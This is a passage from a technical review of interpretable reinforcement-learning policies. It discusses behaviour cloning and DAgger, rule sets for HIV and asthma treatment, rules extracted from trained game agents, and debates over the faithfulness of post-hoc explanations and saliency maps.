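The bins may also be a problem. The number of killer T cells ranges from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands, and Ernst and colleagues plot it on a logarithmic scale. If Randle and colleagues binned the raw counts, the lowest bin would run from almost zero to about 12,000 cells, and a patient with 24 killer T cells would be in the same bin as one with 9,600.

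### Why copying the expert goes wrong

The simplest form of imitation learning, often called behaviour cloning, treats the expert's records as an ordinary classification problem. Randle and colleagues tried this first, but none of the students matched the expert's return. Even an Extra-Trees student, the same type of model as the expert, fell short, and its results varied widely from run to run.

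Suppose a student disagrees with the expert in 1% of the states that the expert visits, which would be an excellent error rate for a classifier. Over an episode of 200 decisions, the student makes two errors on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of making none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Two errors might do little harm if the patient stayed in familiar states, but a wrong drug choice can lead to a state that the expert never visited, because the expert never made that mistake, and where the student has no example to copy. In the worst case, the student then gets every remaining decision wrong. The expected number of errors rises from two to about 114, which is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ over t = 1 to 200.

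*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general result. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, a student with error rate ε on the expert's states can have a total loss over T steps that exceeds the expert's by up to T²ε, and in some problems the excess is close to that limit. With T = 200 and ε = 1%, the limit is 400, but no policy can lose more than 200 in 200 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

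They also show this problem in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The student sometimes ended up pressed against one and stayed there, because no record showed how to get out. Adding more of the expert's games did not help, since the expert never got stuck.

Newer theory is more favorable to plain copying, at least for some students. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the loss in return need not grow with the length of the episode. They assumed that the expert is one of the policies the student could learn, that the class of possible students is not too complex, that the total reward stays within a fixed range, and that training minimizes the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a student for giving the expert's action a low probability. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an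 Atari game, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss in return. Each student was a neural network with the same architecture as its expert.

By contrast, a short decision set of 30 rules almost certainly can't reproduce the choices of 50 full-grown trees. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies students that cannot represent their expert, and measures how far the student's whole episodes differ from the expert's. In the worst case, a method that adds up errors step by step finds a student that is further from the expert than the best available student, by a factor that grows with the number of steps. Copying may therefore fail to find a good short rule set even if one exists. That loss would be part of what this report calls the training gap.

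This does not explain why the Extra-Trees student failed, since it should have been able to represent the expert fairly well. It may have needed more than 150 episodes. The records may also have contained bad examples, because Randle and colleagues made the expert occasionally act at random to reach more states and, as they describe it, recorded those random actions too.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's advice in the states that the student actually reaches:

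1. Let the expert act for some episodes, and record each state with the expert's action.
2. Train a student on these records.
3. Let the student act for more episodes. Ask the expert what it would do in each state the student reaches, and record the answer.
4. Add the new records to the old ones and train a new student on all of them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the student that performs best in a validation test.

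In step 3, the expert can also take over at random, with a probability β that shrinks each round. This keeps poor early students from filling the records with useless states, such as Mario stuck in one place. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, the gain was small. On stages about 4,250 long, the average distance was 3,030 when β was halved each round and 2,980 when the student took full control after the first round.

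In a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers, a student trained with this method stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, each of which added one lap of data. A student trained only on the human expert's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike.

DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate of the best available student on the states collected during training, and u is the most extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within three steps, u is about 3, and with T = 200 and ε = 1% the total extra loss is about 6.

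For HIV, u could be much larger. If a wrong choice sends the patient back to the sick state, the expert may need another 380 days, or 76 decisions, to repair the damage. The limit is then 152 out of a possible 200, which is too high to offer much reassurance.

The guarantee also requires a "no-regret" learner, one whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single student. A random search through candidate rules may not have this property. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that DAgger's bounds depend on such assumptions and do not guarantee performance with a finite amount of data.

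*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors. Its main practical drawback is the time it takes from the expert, and newer versions consult the expert only in unfamiliar or risky states. In a simulator, advice from a trained model takes almost no effort to get. With real patients, a doctor would have to give the advice, and a half-trained student policy would have to choose the treatments.

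### What the decision set achieved

Randle and colleagues began with a grid world, in which an agent moves between squares. They computed the optimal policy and sampled 500 of its decisions, with a little randomness. The decision set trained on these samples reproduced the optimal policy exactly, even without DAgger, so it lost no performance. However, the problem was small and had no continuous measurements to bin.

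In the HIV task, DAgger brought the Extra-Trees student very close to the expert, with much less variation between runs. A single decision tree of depth 10 and an Explainable Boosting Machine also roughly matched the expert. The Explainable Boosting Machine is an additive model that learns a separate curve for each measurement and adds up the curves' values to score each action.

The decision set had 30 rules with at most two conditions each. Its return was highly variable and well below the expert's, but on average it was about ten times that of logistic regression and a hundred times that of random treatment.

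These ratios make more sense given how much more reward the healthy state yields. A policy that brings one patient in ten to the healthy state as quickly as the expert does, and leaves the others sick, would get about a tenth of the expert's return. The decision set's variability is consistent with this explanation, but Randle and colleagues report only total rewards, not how many patients recovered.

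Randle and colleagues argue that the loss in performance may be worth it because the rules are much easier to read. This is hard to accept for a treatment policy, especially when the additive model is available. That model has six measurements and four actions, so a reader can inspect it as 24 curves. Randle and colleagues call it "modestly interpretable", and they concede that 30 rules are not entirely interpretable as a whole either. The depth-10 tree is harder to understand as a whole, but it is easy to follow for one patient.

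When Randle and colleagues varied the number of bins, using Extra-Trees students, the students that agreed more with the expert did not always get a higher return. This may be because some decisions matter more than others. In Ernst and colleagues' schedule, the most important decisions come in the first 380 days. A student that never prescribed anything would agree with 62% of the decisions in that schedule, but its patients would stay sick. VIPER, a variant of DAgger that Randle and colleagues cite but did not use, addresses this by taking the expert's Q-values into account.

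### Binning, rule selection or format

Nobody has computed the best return that 30 two-condition rules can earn in this simulator, so we can't say exactly how much of the loss comes from requiring an interpretable policy. Training clearly accounts for part of it. Randle and colleagues ranked the learned rules by accuracy, kept different numbers of them, and found that the return fell when they kept more than 30. Allowing a policy more rules can't lower the best possible return, because the extra rules can always repeat ones already there. The search must therefore have chosen some rules that lowered the return, which Randle and colleagues attribute to its random sampling. The 30 rules they kept are unlikely to be the best 30 available.

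The randomness of the search may be more harmful within DAgger, because the advice comes from states that the current student reaches. That advice is less useful if the next run of the search returns a very different rule set, as Filip and Kliegr found it can.

The search is also slow. Thirty bins for each of six measurements give 180 conditions and 13,500 pairs of conditions on different measurements. With four actions, there are up to 54,720 candidate rules before the mining step discards the rare ones, and the original code already ran poorly with more than 1,000. Randle and colleagues stopped at 100 rounds of DAgger because those took about 15 hours, although logistic regression had done best with 500. More rounds might have helped the decision set, but the depth-10 tree needed only 100. A faster selection method would at least make longer training possible. *Diverse Rule Sets* describes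 one whose computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates, rather than to its square as in the original method, and reports better performance.

Binning could hurt the decision set much more than the other students. It lowered performance only slightly in the plain-copying test, but a large collection of trees can combine many bins in a way that 30 short rules can't. If each condition names a single bin, as the encoding implies, a threshold like "more than 5,000 virus particles" needs a separate rule for every bin above that level, whereas a tree can express it in one split.

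*QCBA* made decision sets smaller and more accurate with a procedure that repairs such rules using the original numbers. In one example, a rule covers temperatures from 25 to 30 and humidity from 40 to 60. The procedure first shrinks these ranges to the nearest data points, then trims edges where the rule is wrong, then widens the ranges as long as the rule's precision does not drop. Randle and colleagues did not try anything similar.

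A decision set can express any policy that a tree can, so the unordered format probably doesn't explain the weaker performance. Keeping the set short may well reduce performance, since the trees reached the expert's return only at a depth of about 10. Rewriting the depth-10 tree with one rule per leaf could take as many as 1,024 rules, with up to ten conditions each. A tree of depth 5, with at most 32 leaves, would be closer in size to the decision set.

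A fairer comparison would give a tree the same bins and only 30 leaves, and would allow the decision set's conditions to cover ranges. If the two then performed alike, most of the original difference would be due to the encoding and the size limit. If the decision set still did worse, rule selection would be the most likely cause.

### Rules trained on reward itself

Randle and colleagues used an expert because decision sets are not differentiable. Many reinforcement-learning methods improve a policy by adjusting its numbers in tiny steps, which doesn't work for a decision set because a rule is either in the set or not. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, show that rules can be learned from reward without an expert to copy. They give each action its own collection of weighted rules instead of using a decision set. An action's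 estimated Q-value is the sum of the weights of its rules that match the current state, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Every matching rule counts, so the policy needs no tie-breaker when several match.

Training resembles fitted Q iteration, but the agent learns as it acts. It stores its experiences, including those from occasional random actions, and draws a small random batch of them at each step. For each experience in the batch, it computes a target equal to the reward plus the discounted best Q-value of the next state, according to an older copy of the rules. It then fits each action's rules to the targets. In the first fit, it adds rules one at a time and recalculates all the weights after each addition. In later updates, it replaces rules by removing the one with the smallest weight, recalculating the remaining weights, adding the new rule that best reduces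 the remaining error and recalculating all the weights. It stops when replacements no longer reduce the error or when it reaches a set limit.

The main experiments use ten rules per action, which makes 20 for Blackjack, with two actions, and 30 for Mountain Car, with three. These policies are about as large as the HIV decision set, but harder to read one rule at a time. In Blackjack, one rule adds 0.349 to the value of sticking (taking no more cards) when the player has 20 or more. Another subtracts 0.538 from that value when the dealer shows 9 or higher and the player has no more than 20. Both apply to a player with 20 against a dealer's 9. The agent takes another card only if the total for doing so is higher than the total for sticking, and the reader has to add up both to find out. The second rule therefore doesn't by itself suggest taking another card, although Yang and colleagues interpret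 it that way.

Yang and colleagues compared the rules with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each combination of state and action, and with three standard neural-network methods (DQN, A2C and PPO). The scores are averages over ten runs, and higher is better. The Blackjack figures are presumably shares of games won. Postman is a delivery task on grids of three sizes.

| Task | Rules | Tabular | DQN | A2C | PPO |
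|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −147.65 | −148.99 | −147.51 | −157.24 | −150.4 |
| Cliff Walk | −13.00 | −13.00 | −13.00 | −14.62 | −101.31 |
| Taxi | −21.49 | 10.60 | 3.27 | not given | −64.14 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Postman 4×4 | 34.25 | 34.83 | 22.95 | −90.28 | 24.52 |
| Postman 5×5 | 32.51 | 35.75 | 33.84 | 15.79 | −58.11 |
| Postman 7×7 | 28.60 | 28.23 | 27.26 | 2.87 | −91.58 |

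The rules do at least as well as A2C and PPO on every task with a score for both. However, PPO did very badly on problems as easy as Cliff Walk, which suggests poor tuning or too little training and makes the result less impressive. The tabular method is harder to beat on problems this small. The rules roughly match it on five of the seven tasks, but trail it by about 3 points on the 5×5 Postman grid and by 32 points on Taxi, where the agent has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination.

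Yang and colleagues attribute the Taxi result to the fixed number of rules, which would mean that the limit that keeps the policy interpretable also lowers its performance. But they varied that number only in Mountain Car, where ten rules per action earned the highest reward, while 50 reached the goal most often but took more steps. They suggest that the larger sets of rules overfitted. As with the HIV rules, raising the limit on rules can't lower the best possible return, so the lower reward with 50 rules must come from training. Training could also explain some of the loss on Taxi, and running Taxi with more rules per action would be an easy first check.

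## Rules extracted afterwards to explain a trained agent

When an agent follows rules to choose an HIV patient's drugs or play Blackjack, any weakness in the rules lowers the return. If the rules are instead extracted afterwards to explain a trained network, the network still selects the actions, so mistakes in the rules don't lower the return but are easier to miss.

### Six rules for an agent that avoids lava

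McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) tried this on a 5 by 5 grid in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*. A DQN agent sees an image of the whole grid and can go forward, turn left or turn right. It has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava, which ends the episode. They trained the agent three times from different random starts. On average, the three versions earned a reward of 1.83 out of a possible 1.9 and reached the goal in 97% of test episodes.

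To describe this behaviour, McCarthy and colleagues recorded 500 test episodes from each version. At each step they noted the action and whether each square in a three-by-two patch in front of the agent held lava, wall, goal or nothing. They then fitted Boolean decision rules, a classifier for two-way questions that balances accuracy against simplicity. A typical model has the form "turn if there is lava ahead, or if there is a wall ahead and nothing on the left". Each condition joined by "or" works like a rule in a decision set. The rules can't clash, because they all predict the same answer and the default is the other one. Covering the three actions takes two models, one to choose between going forward and turning, and one to choose between turning left and turning right.

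| Rule | Share of matching cases in which the agent did this |
|---|---|
| Lava ahead: turn | 99% |
| Wall ahead: turn | 58% |
| Wall on the left: turn right | 88% |
| Goal on the right: turn right | 100% |
| Lava ahead and ahead to the right: turn right | 85% |
| Lava ahead, nothing ahead to the right, nothing on the left: turn right | 69% |

The first rule is correct in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% the agent walked into the lava. Those cases matter most for safety, so someone who read only the rule would think the agent safer than it is.

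According to the second rule, the agent tried to go forward 42% of the time when a wall was ahead, which seems far too often for an agent that nearly always reaches the goal. In some failed episodes it got stuck in one place until time ran out, so a few episodes may account for most of these attempts. One of the three versions of the agent may also be much worse than the others, but readers can't check this because the rules describe all three together.

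The rules and the network will inevitably disagree sometimes, because the network takes the whole grid as input and the rules use only a few squares. If the goal is behind the agent, the agent has a reason to turn that the rules can't represent. This probably helps explain why the two turning rules together predicted only 80% of the choices between going forward and turning.

### When a state has two right answers

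Correct rules can also look wrong. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid of 20 by 20 squares with the goal in the top right corner. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering any of a few muddy squares near the middle.

From the square in column 5 and row 5 (counting from 0), the goal is 14 columns and 14 rows away, so going up and going right are equally good. An ordinary rule learner needs a single label for each state, so in their comparison Coppens and colleagues pick one of the good actions at random. If this square is labelled "up" and its neighbours "right", the learner has to either add conditions that single out the square or accept an error that would not make the agent perform worse. This happens across most of the grid, so the learner ends up with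 extra rules for differences that don't matter.

Their solution is to label each state with the set of all its good actions. An action belongs to the set if the agent gives it at least 90% of the probability of the most likely action. If the agent goes up with probability 0.48 and right with probability 0.45, both qualify. They then adapt CN2, the rule learner that did well on the medical data, to accept these sets. It scores a candidate rule by its weighted relative accuracy,

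(Ê/E) × (P̂/Ê − P/E),

where E is the number of examples and Ê the number that the rule covers. P is the number of examples for which the rule's action is a correct label, and P̂ is the number of those that the rule covers. A good rule covers many examples and is right about them more often than its action would be overall.

We can calculate the effect if we ignore the mud. Apart from the goal, the grid has 399 squares. The rule "go right unless you are in the last column" covers 380 of them, and the rule "go right only in the top row" covers 19. With one random label per square, both rules score 0.024 on average, because the broad rule appears to be wrong on almost half of its squares. When each square is labelled with a set of actions instead, the broad rule is correct everywhere and scores 0.045, while the narrow one scores 0.002.

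With these sets, the adapted CN2 needs only two rules: go right in columns 0 to 18, and go up in column 19. The method produces a decision list in general, but the order of these two rules doesn't matter because they never overlap. They match one of the optimal actions in nearly every square, yet an agent that followed them would sometimes walk through the mud. A second stage splits the first rule into six and restores the optimal return.

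Coppens and colleagues then tried a Mario game, where the agent sees the 10 by 10 squares around Mario. The first stage produced ten rules, seven for jumping and three for moving right. Jumping is usually the best action, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level, and the ten rules achieved a low return when used to play. For the second stage, the researchers let the network play, noted where the rules would have chosen a different action, and relearned the rules with those cases added. DAgger would have used the rules to choose the actions during play instead. Over 50 episodes, the refined rules achieved about the same return as the network.

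The refined rules are harder to read. One has seven conditions, and Coppens and colleagues don't say how many refined rules there are in total. They suggest showing people the ten short rules first, with the refinements underneath. That seems sensible as long as people know that the short rules alone would play badly.

### Agreement and return on a lunar lander

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, report a clear case of higher agreement with the agent accompanying lower return. They trained agents with DQN, PPO and A2C, recorded the agents' actions in the states they visited, and fitted three simple models to each agent's records. Then they let each model play in the agent's place.

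In the LunarLander task, an agent has to land a spacecraft softly by firing its left, main or right engine or doing nothing. The state consists of eight measurements, such as height, speed and angle. A decision tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78.0% of states. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the measurements for each action and picks the action with the highest sum, did so in 73.0%. The tree was therefore the better description by the usual measure, but it achieved only 45.6% of the agent's return, while logistic regression achieved 198.4%.

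| Agent | Tree's return | Logistic regression's return | Linear regression's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it predicts the number of the action and rounds it. The engines are numbered 1 (left), 2 (main) and 3 (right), so a state halfway between "fire left" and "fire right" gets "fire main".

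The DQN agent was probably poor, which makes the 198.4% less impressive. Qian and colleagues give the returns only as percentages, but if linear regression crashed about equally badly when it copied the DQN and PPO agents, then for every 100 points the PPO agent earned, the DQN agent earned about 18, the tree that copied it 8 and the logistic regression that copied it 35. Some of the actions on which logistic regression differed from the agent must have corrected the agent's mistakes, or at least led to states where the agent's usual actions worked better.

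Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. This is right if the simple model will replace the agent. If the agent stays in control, a model that earns twice the agent's return describes it badly, because it leaves out whatever makes the agent fail. A good description should earn close to 100% of the agent's return, so 198% is as much of a warning as 46%. Even 100% wouldn't prove that the description is accurate, since two quite different policies can earn the same return.

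High agreement can also mean very little. On the Atari game MsPacman, the A2C agent took the same action at every step, so a single-leaf tree agreed with it perfectly. When several actions are equally good, agreement can be low without any loss in performance. In the muddy grid, the two-rule policy would agree only about half the time with an agent that chose randomly between up and right.

Qian and colleagues print the lander's trees cut to a depth of three but report results (agreement with the agent and return) only for the full trees. A printed tree is therefore a different policy from both the agent and the full tree, and its agreement with the agent is unknown.

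Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar result outside sequential problems by fitting simple models to the outputs of neural networks that predict numbers. Some of the simple models matched the network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data.

### Rudin's argument, premise by premise

Rudin argues that people should not rely on such explanations for important decisions. Her argument has roughly these steps:

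1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that is supposed to reproduce what the first one does.
2. If it did so completely, nobody would need the black box, because the explanation could take its place.
3. If it doesn't, it is wrong for some inputs.
4. Users can't know for certain which inputs those are.
5. They therefore can't trust the explanation, and it gives them no good reason to trust the black box.

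The second premise holds exactly for policies, because a rule set that gives the agent's action in every state would achieve the same return as the agent. There would then be no performance reason to keep the network.

Extracted rules can match an agent's actions very closely and still explain them incorrectly. In Rudin's example, a model uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A second model could mimic those predictions fairly well by using race, but it would misrepresent how the first model works.

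The fourth premise seems weaker for rules that predict actions. If the rules predict "turn" and the agent goes forward, anyone watching can see the mismatch, and engineers could run the rules alongside the agent and log every disagreement. Neither check covers states that haven't occurred yet, which is a serious limitation if the first disagreement is a step into lava. Nor does either check show whether the rule gives the right reason when the actions match.

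### Heatmaps that mislead

The fourth premise is much stronger against saliency maps, a popular kind of explanation that highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the output. A saliency map doesn't predict an action, so nobody can check it by watching what the agent does. It also leaves out how the network used the highlighted area. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for the same picture, one with the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other with the evidence for a flute.

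Researchers often test whether a saliency map is faithful by hiding the parts of the screen it marks as important and measuring how much the agent's performance drops, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They may also hide the unimportant parts, which should make little difference. But a screen with missing pieces may be unlike anything the agent saw in training, so the agent could fail for that reason alone.

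In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested claims that people had based on saliency maps of Atari agents. They turned the claims into predictions about what the agent would do if the scene were different, then changed the game to check them, for example by mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout. They found that the claims were often subjective and impossible to refute, and recommended using saliency maps to explore ideas rather than to explain behaviour.

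Explanations of a trained network are hard to check because nobody knows the network's real reasons. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) therefore rebuilds the Atari console as a program whose every step is known and to which gradient-based explanation methods can be applied. Researchers can use it to check whether a method finds the true causes of what appears on the screen. A method that passes could still be wrong about an agent, because only the console's workings are known, not those of the network that plays on it.

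Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people scenes from the game with one of four kinds of explanation and asked which goal the agent had. Random guesses would be correct 25% of the time.

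| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With the saliency map, people did no better than chance, and for every goal the most common answer was wrong. They often mistook the agent that was trying to die for one that was eating dots. They felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those were right.

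The test somewhat disadvantages saliency maps, which are meant to explain the next action rather than a long-term goal. Towers and colleagues also had no group without explanations, so the maps may have misled people or just failed to help them. Still, people's ratings of how well they understood the explanations did not track their accuracy, which is a good reason not to judge explanations by those ratings.

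### Debugging with an incomplete account

One reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be useful even if it is partly wrong. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, note that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps. This doesn't contradict the Ms. Pacman result, because a radiologist can look at the highlighted area and judge it independently, while the Ms. Pacman participants had to guess what the highlighting meant.

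*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations to scientific models, which simplify the world but still help people understand it. The comparison works best when people know where the simplification fails, and the article calls for clear limits on where an interpretation is valid. The agreement figures for the lava rules are a modest example of such limits, because they show that "wall ahead: turn" is much less reliable than "lava ahead: turn".

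Even a perfectly faithful explanation only describes the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that such an explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world but can't confirm them. For example, a rule that correctly describes when an agent managing HIV treatment stops the drugs is not evidence that stopping them at those times is good for patients.

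For debugging, though, people want to know about the model itself. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) show in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* that a partial account can be enough to find faults. They mined rules from DQN agents in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, and kept only those that were at least 90% accurate and applied in at least 1% of cases. One rule was that Pac-Man doesn't go north if there is a wall and no food in that direction.

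They then used known symmetries of the game to extend each rule so that it also covered east, south and west, and forced the agent to obey the extended rules. If its return rose significantly, the agent had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in the symmetric ones. In Pac-Man, 8% to 16% of the extended rules exposed such a weakness, compared with at most 4% of random rules. In three of the five driving tasks, however, random rules exposed more weaknesses.

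Enforcing a combination of the helpful rules raised the average return from 1,591 to 2,014 in the original Pac-Man level and from 48 to 194 in one driving task. Training the agents for twice as long gave average returns of only 1,552 and 74. McCarthy and colleagues similarly suggest that their agent would be safer if "lava ahead: turn" were a constraint, which would make the rule part of the policy rather than a description of it.

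These gains don't show that reading the rules helps anyone. The improvement came from human knowledge of symmetry and from testing many rules automatically, so Rudin's objection that engineers now have two models to debug still stands. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a more direct test. An AI coding agent would use an explanation method to repair a deliberately broken agent, and the score would be the repaired agent's return. The baseline would be a second coding agent with no explanation. They have published only the design so far.

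Rachum and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. One tested whether non-experts could identify the flaw in a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. The share who did rose from 57% to 90% when they saw how the scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. In another study, a language model predicted behaviour no better with any of the explanation methods than with no explanation.

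### Full performance and missing vocabulary

McCarthy and colleagues also defend explanations by arguing that the black box keeps its full performance. It does, but this is an advantage only if a readable policy would perform worse, and they didn't train one for comparison. Their network also wasn't perfect. The whole 5 by 5 grid is visible, so a short, readable path-finding program could solve it without touching the lava.

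A third reply is that some tasks have no known readable policy. Rudin accepts that such tasks may exist, although she says she has never come across one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her claim that simple models usually perform as well as complex ones mainly concerns data whose features already have a clear meaning, and she acknowledges deep learning's large advantages in computer vision.

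Rules extracted afterwards are readable only if their features are meaningful. In MsPacman, the trees of Qian and colleagues matched the returns of the DQN and PPO agents almost exactly, but their inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. A test such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" means nothing to a player, who can follow the tree to the correct action without learning anything about the game.

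Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out a MsPacman tree's action in four states. However, the participants probably saw a tree from a forerunner of the method instead of the new one. The questions use features 2, 4 and 12, with values in the thousands, and those are the features in a tree from the earlier paper, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026).

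The case for extracted rules is therefore strongest when the available named features are enough to describe most of what an agent does but not enough to choose good actions. The lava rules are an example, because the few squares in front of the agent explain most of its turns but often don't include the goal.

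## Treatment rules learned from patient records

Randle and colleagues could run their HIV rules in a simulator and add up the reward. Most diseases have no trusted simulator, and researchers can't let a half-trained policy treat real patients, so they work from records of what doctors prescribed and what happened next. The records don't show how the same patients would have done on a different drug, so researchers have to estimate that, both to learn the rules and to evaluate them.

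### A decision list for asthma

Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes*, learned a decision list from the records of 60,048 asthma patients. Each patient had received either quick-relief medication or long-term controller drugs. The outcome score depends on how long the patient then went without an attack: 100 for at least four months, 66 for two months, 33 for one month and 0 for less than two weeks. The list has six rules:

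1. If spirometry (a breathing test) is positive and the patient has had asthma before and has a bad cough, prescribe controller drugs.
2. Else if spirometry is positive and the patient has not had asthma before, prescribe quick relief.
3. Else if the patient is a woman of 40 or over who is short of breath and has had asthma before, prescribe controller drugs.
4. Else if the peak-flow test is positive and the patient wheezes and has no earlier respiratory problems, prescribe quick relief.
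5. Else if the patient has chest pain, earlier respiratory problems and a positive methacholine test, prescribe controller drugs.
6. Else prescribe quick relief.

The learning algorithm looks for the list with the highest value of

λ₁ × average outcome − λ₂ × average testing cost − λ₃ × average treatment cost,

where the λs are weights. Lakkaraju and Rudin set the costs according to how much trouble each item causes the patient. Asking about age or a symptom costs 1, peak flow 2, spirometry 4 and methacholine 6. Quick relief costs 10 and controller drugs cost 15.

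The cost of assessing a patient includes every test and question in the rules up to and including the one that applies. Checking the first rule costs 6, for spirometry and two questions, while reaching the end of the list costs about 20. The order of the rules therefore also sets the order of the tests, with the most expensive one last. A decision set has no such order, so being certain of a single action could require every test.

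### Filling in the missing outcomes

If the list prescribes controller drugs for a patient who was given quick-relief drugs, the records contain no outcome for that choice. Lakkaraju and Rudin address this with doubly robust estimation, which combines two models fitted to the records. One predicts each patient's outcome under each treatment, and the other estimates the patient's propensity, the probability that a doctor would choose a given treatment for them.

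Suppose the list prescribes controller drugs for a patient. The outcome model predicts a score of 70 on those drugs, and doctors prescribe them to 40% of similar patients. If the patient got quick-relief drugs instead, the estimate is the prediction, 70. If the patient got controller drugs and scored 100, the prediction was 30 too low. Such an error can be observed only in the 40% of similar patients who get controller drugs, so the method divides it by 0.4 before adding it to the prediction, which gives 70 + 30/0.4 = 145.

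An estimate of 145 can be used in an average even though the scale stops at 100. Suppose four of ten such patients got controller drugs and scored 100, 100, 66 and 66. Their estimates are 145, 145, 60 and 60, and the other six patients count as 70 each. The average is 83, the same as the average of the four real scores, even though the outcome model was 13 points too low. Likewise, if the outcome model is right on average, its errors cancel out and a wrong propensity does not bias the result.

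So only one of the two models has to be right. Neither helps if doctors acted on something missing from the records, such as how ill the patient looked.

### Searching for the list

Finding the best list is NP-hard, so Lakkaraju and Rudin use a type of tree search common in game-playing programs. The search starts with an empty list, and each move either adds a rule from a pool of frequent combinations of conditions or adds the default and ends the list. Over 50,000 rounds, it returns more often to partial lists that have scored well but still tries those it has explored less. The Markov decision process in the paper's title is this process of building a list, so its states are unfinished lists rather than stages of a patient's illness.

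The search also drops unfinished lists that can't beat the best complete list found so far. To calculate an upper limit on an unfinished list's score, it assumes that every patient not yet covered will get the best treatment for them, free of charge and without further tests. If the list has 30 points so far and the remaining patients could add at most 25, it can reach only 55 and can't beat a complete list that scores 58.

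| Policy | Outcome | Testing cost | Treatment cost | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list (Lakkaraju and Rudin) | 74.38 | 13.87 | 11.81 | 6 |
| The same method without the cost terms | 79.37 | 18.28 | 12.88 | 9 |
| Earlier decision-list method | 71.88 | 18.58 | 11.83 | 8 |
| Outcome weighted learning | 71.02 | 25 | 12.38 | – |
| Modified covariate approach | 70.32 | 19.53 | 12.01 | – |
| Doctors | 68.32 | – | 12.28 | – |

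The list's estimated outcome is better than those of the best rival and the doctors, and its tests cost less than any rival's. Only 8.23% of patients need the methacholine test. That figure presumably counts only the patients who reach the fifth rule with chest pain and earlier respiratory problems, since the test can't change anyone else's treatment.

Limiting costs lowers performance more here than keeping the policy readable does. Without the cost terms, the same method finds a nine-rule list that scores five points higher. The treatment costs imply that this longer list gives controller drugs to about 58% of patients, compared with 36% for the published list and 46% for the doctors. Whether five points are worth the extra drugs and tests depends on costs that Lakkaraju and Rudin chose themselves. They report limiting the average testing cost to 4 when they tuned the weights, but that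 can't be right for the published list, because the tests for its first rule alone cost 6.

The list's lead over the doctors is less certain than it looks in the table. The doctors' 68.32 is an average of real outcomes. For the list, Lakkaraju and Rudin used the real outcome when the doctor had made the same choice and the outcome model's prediction otherwise, without the doubly robust correction. That model is a linear regression, and they had also used it to guide the search. If it overrates controller drugs for some group of patients, the search will tend to favor lists that prescribe them to that group, and the same error will then raise the list's score.

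Lakkaraju and Rudin also applied the method to bail, apparently using the same 86,152 defendants as the earlier decision-set work. This time the rules assign each defendant an action, either release with conditions or release without them. The seven-rule list has an estimated outcome of 79.2, compared with 77.6 for the best rival method and 69.37 for the judges. It never uses the drug or mental-health tests. It has no option to detain because the records cover only people whom a court released.

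### Unordered rules as boxes

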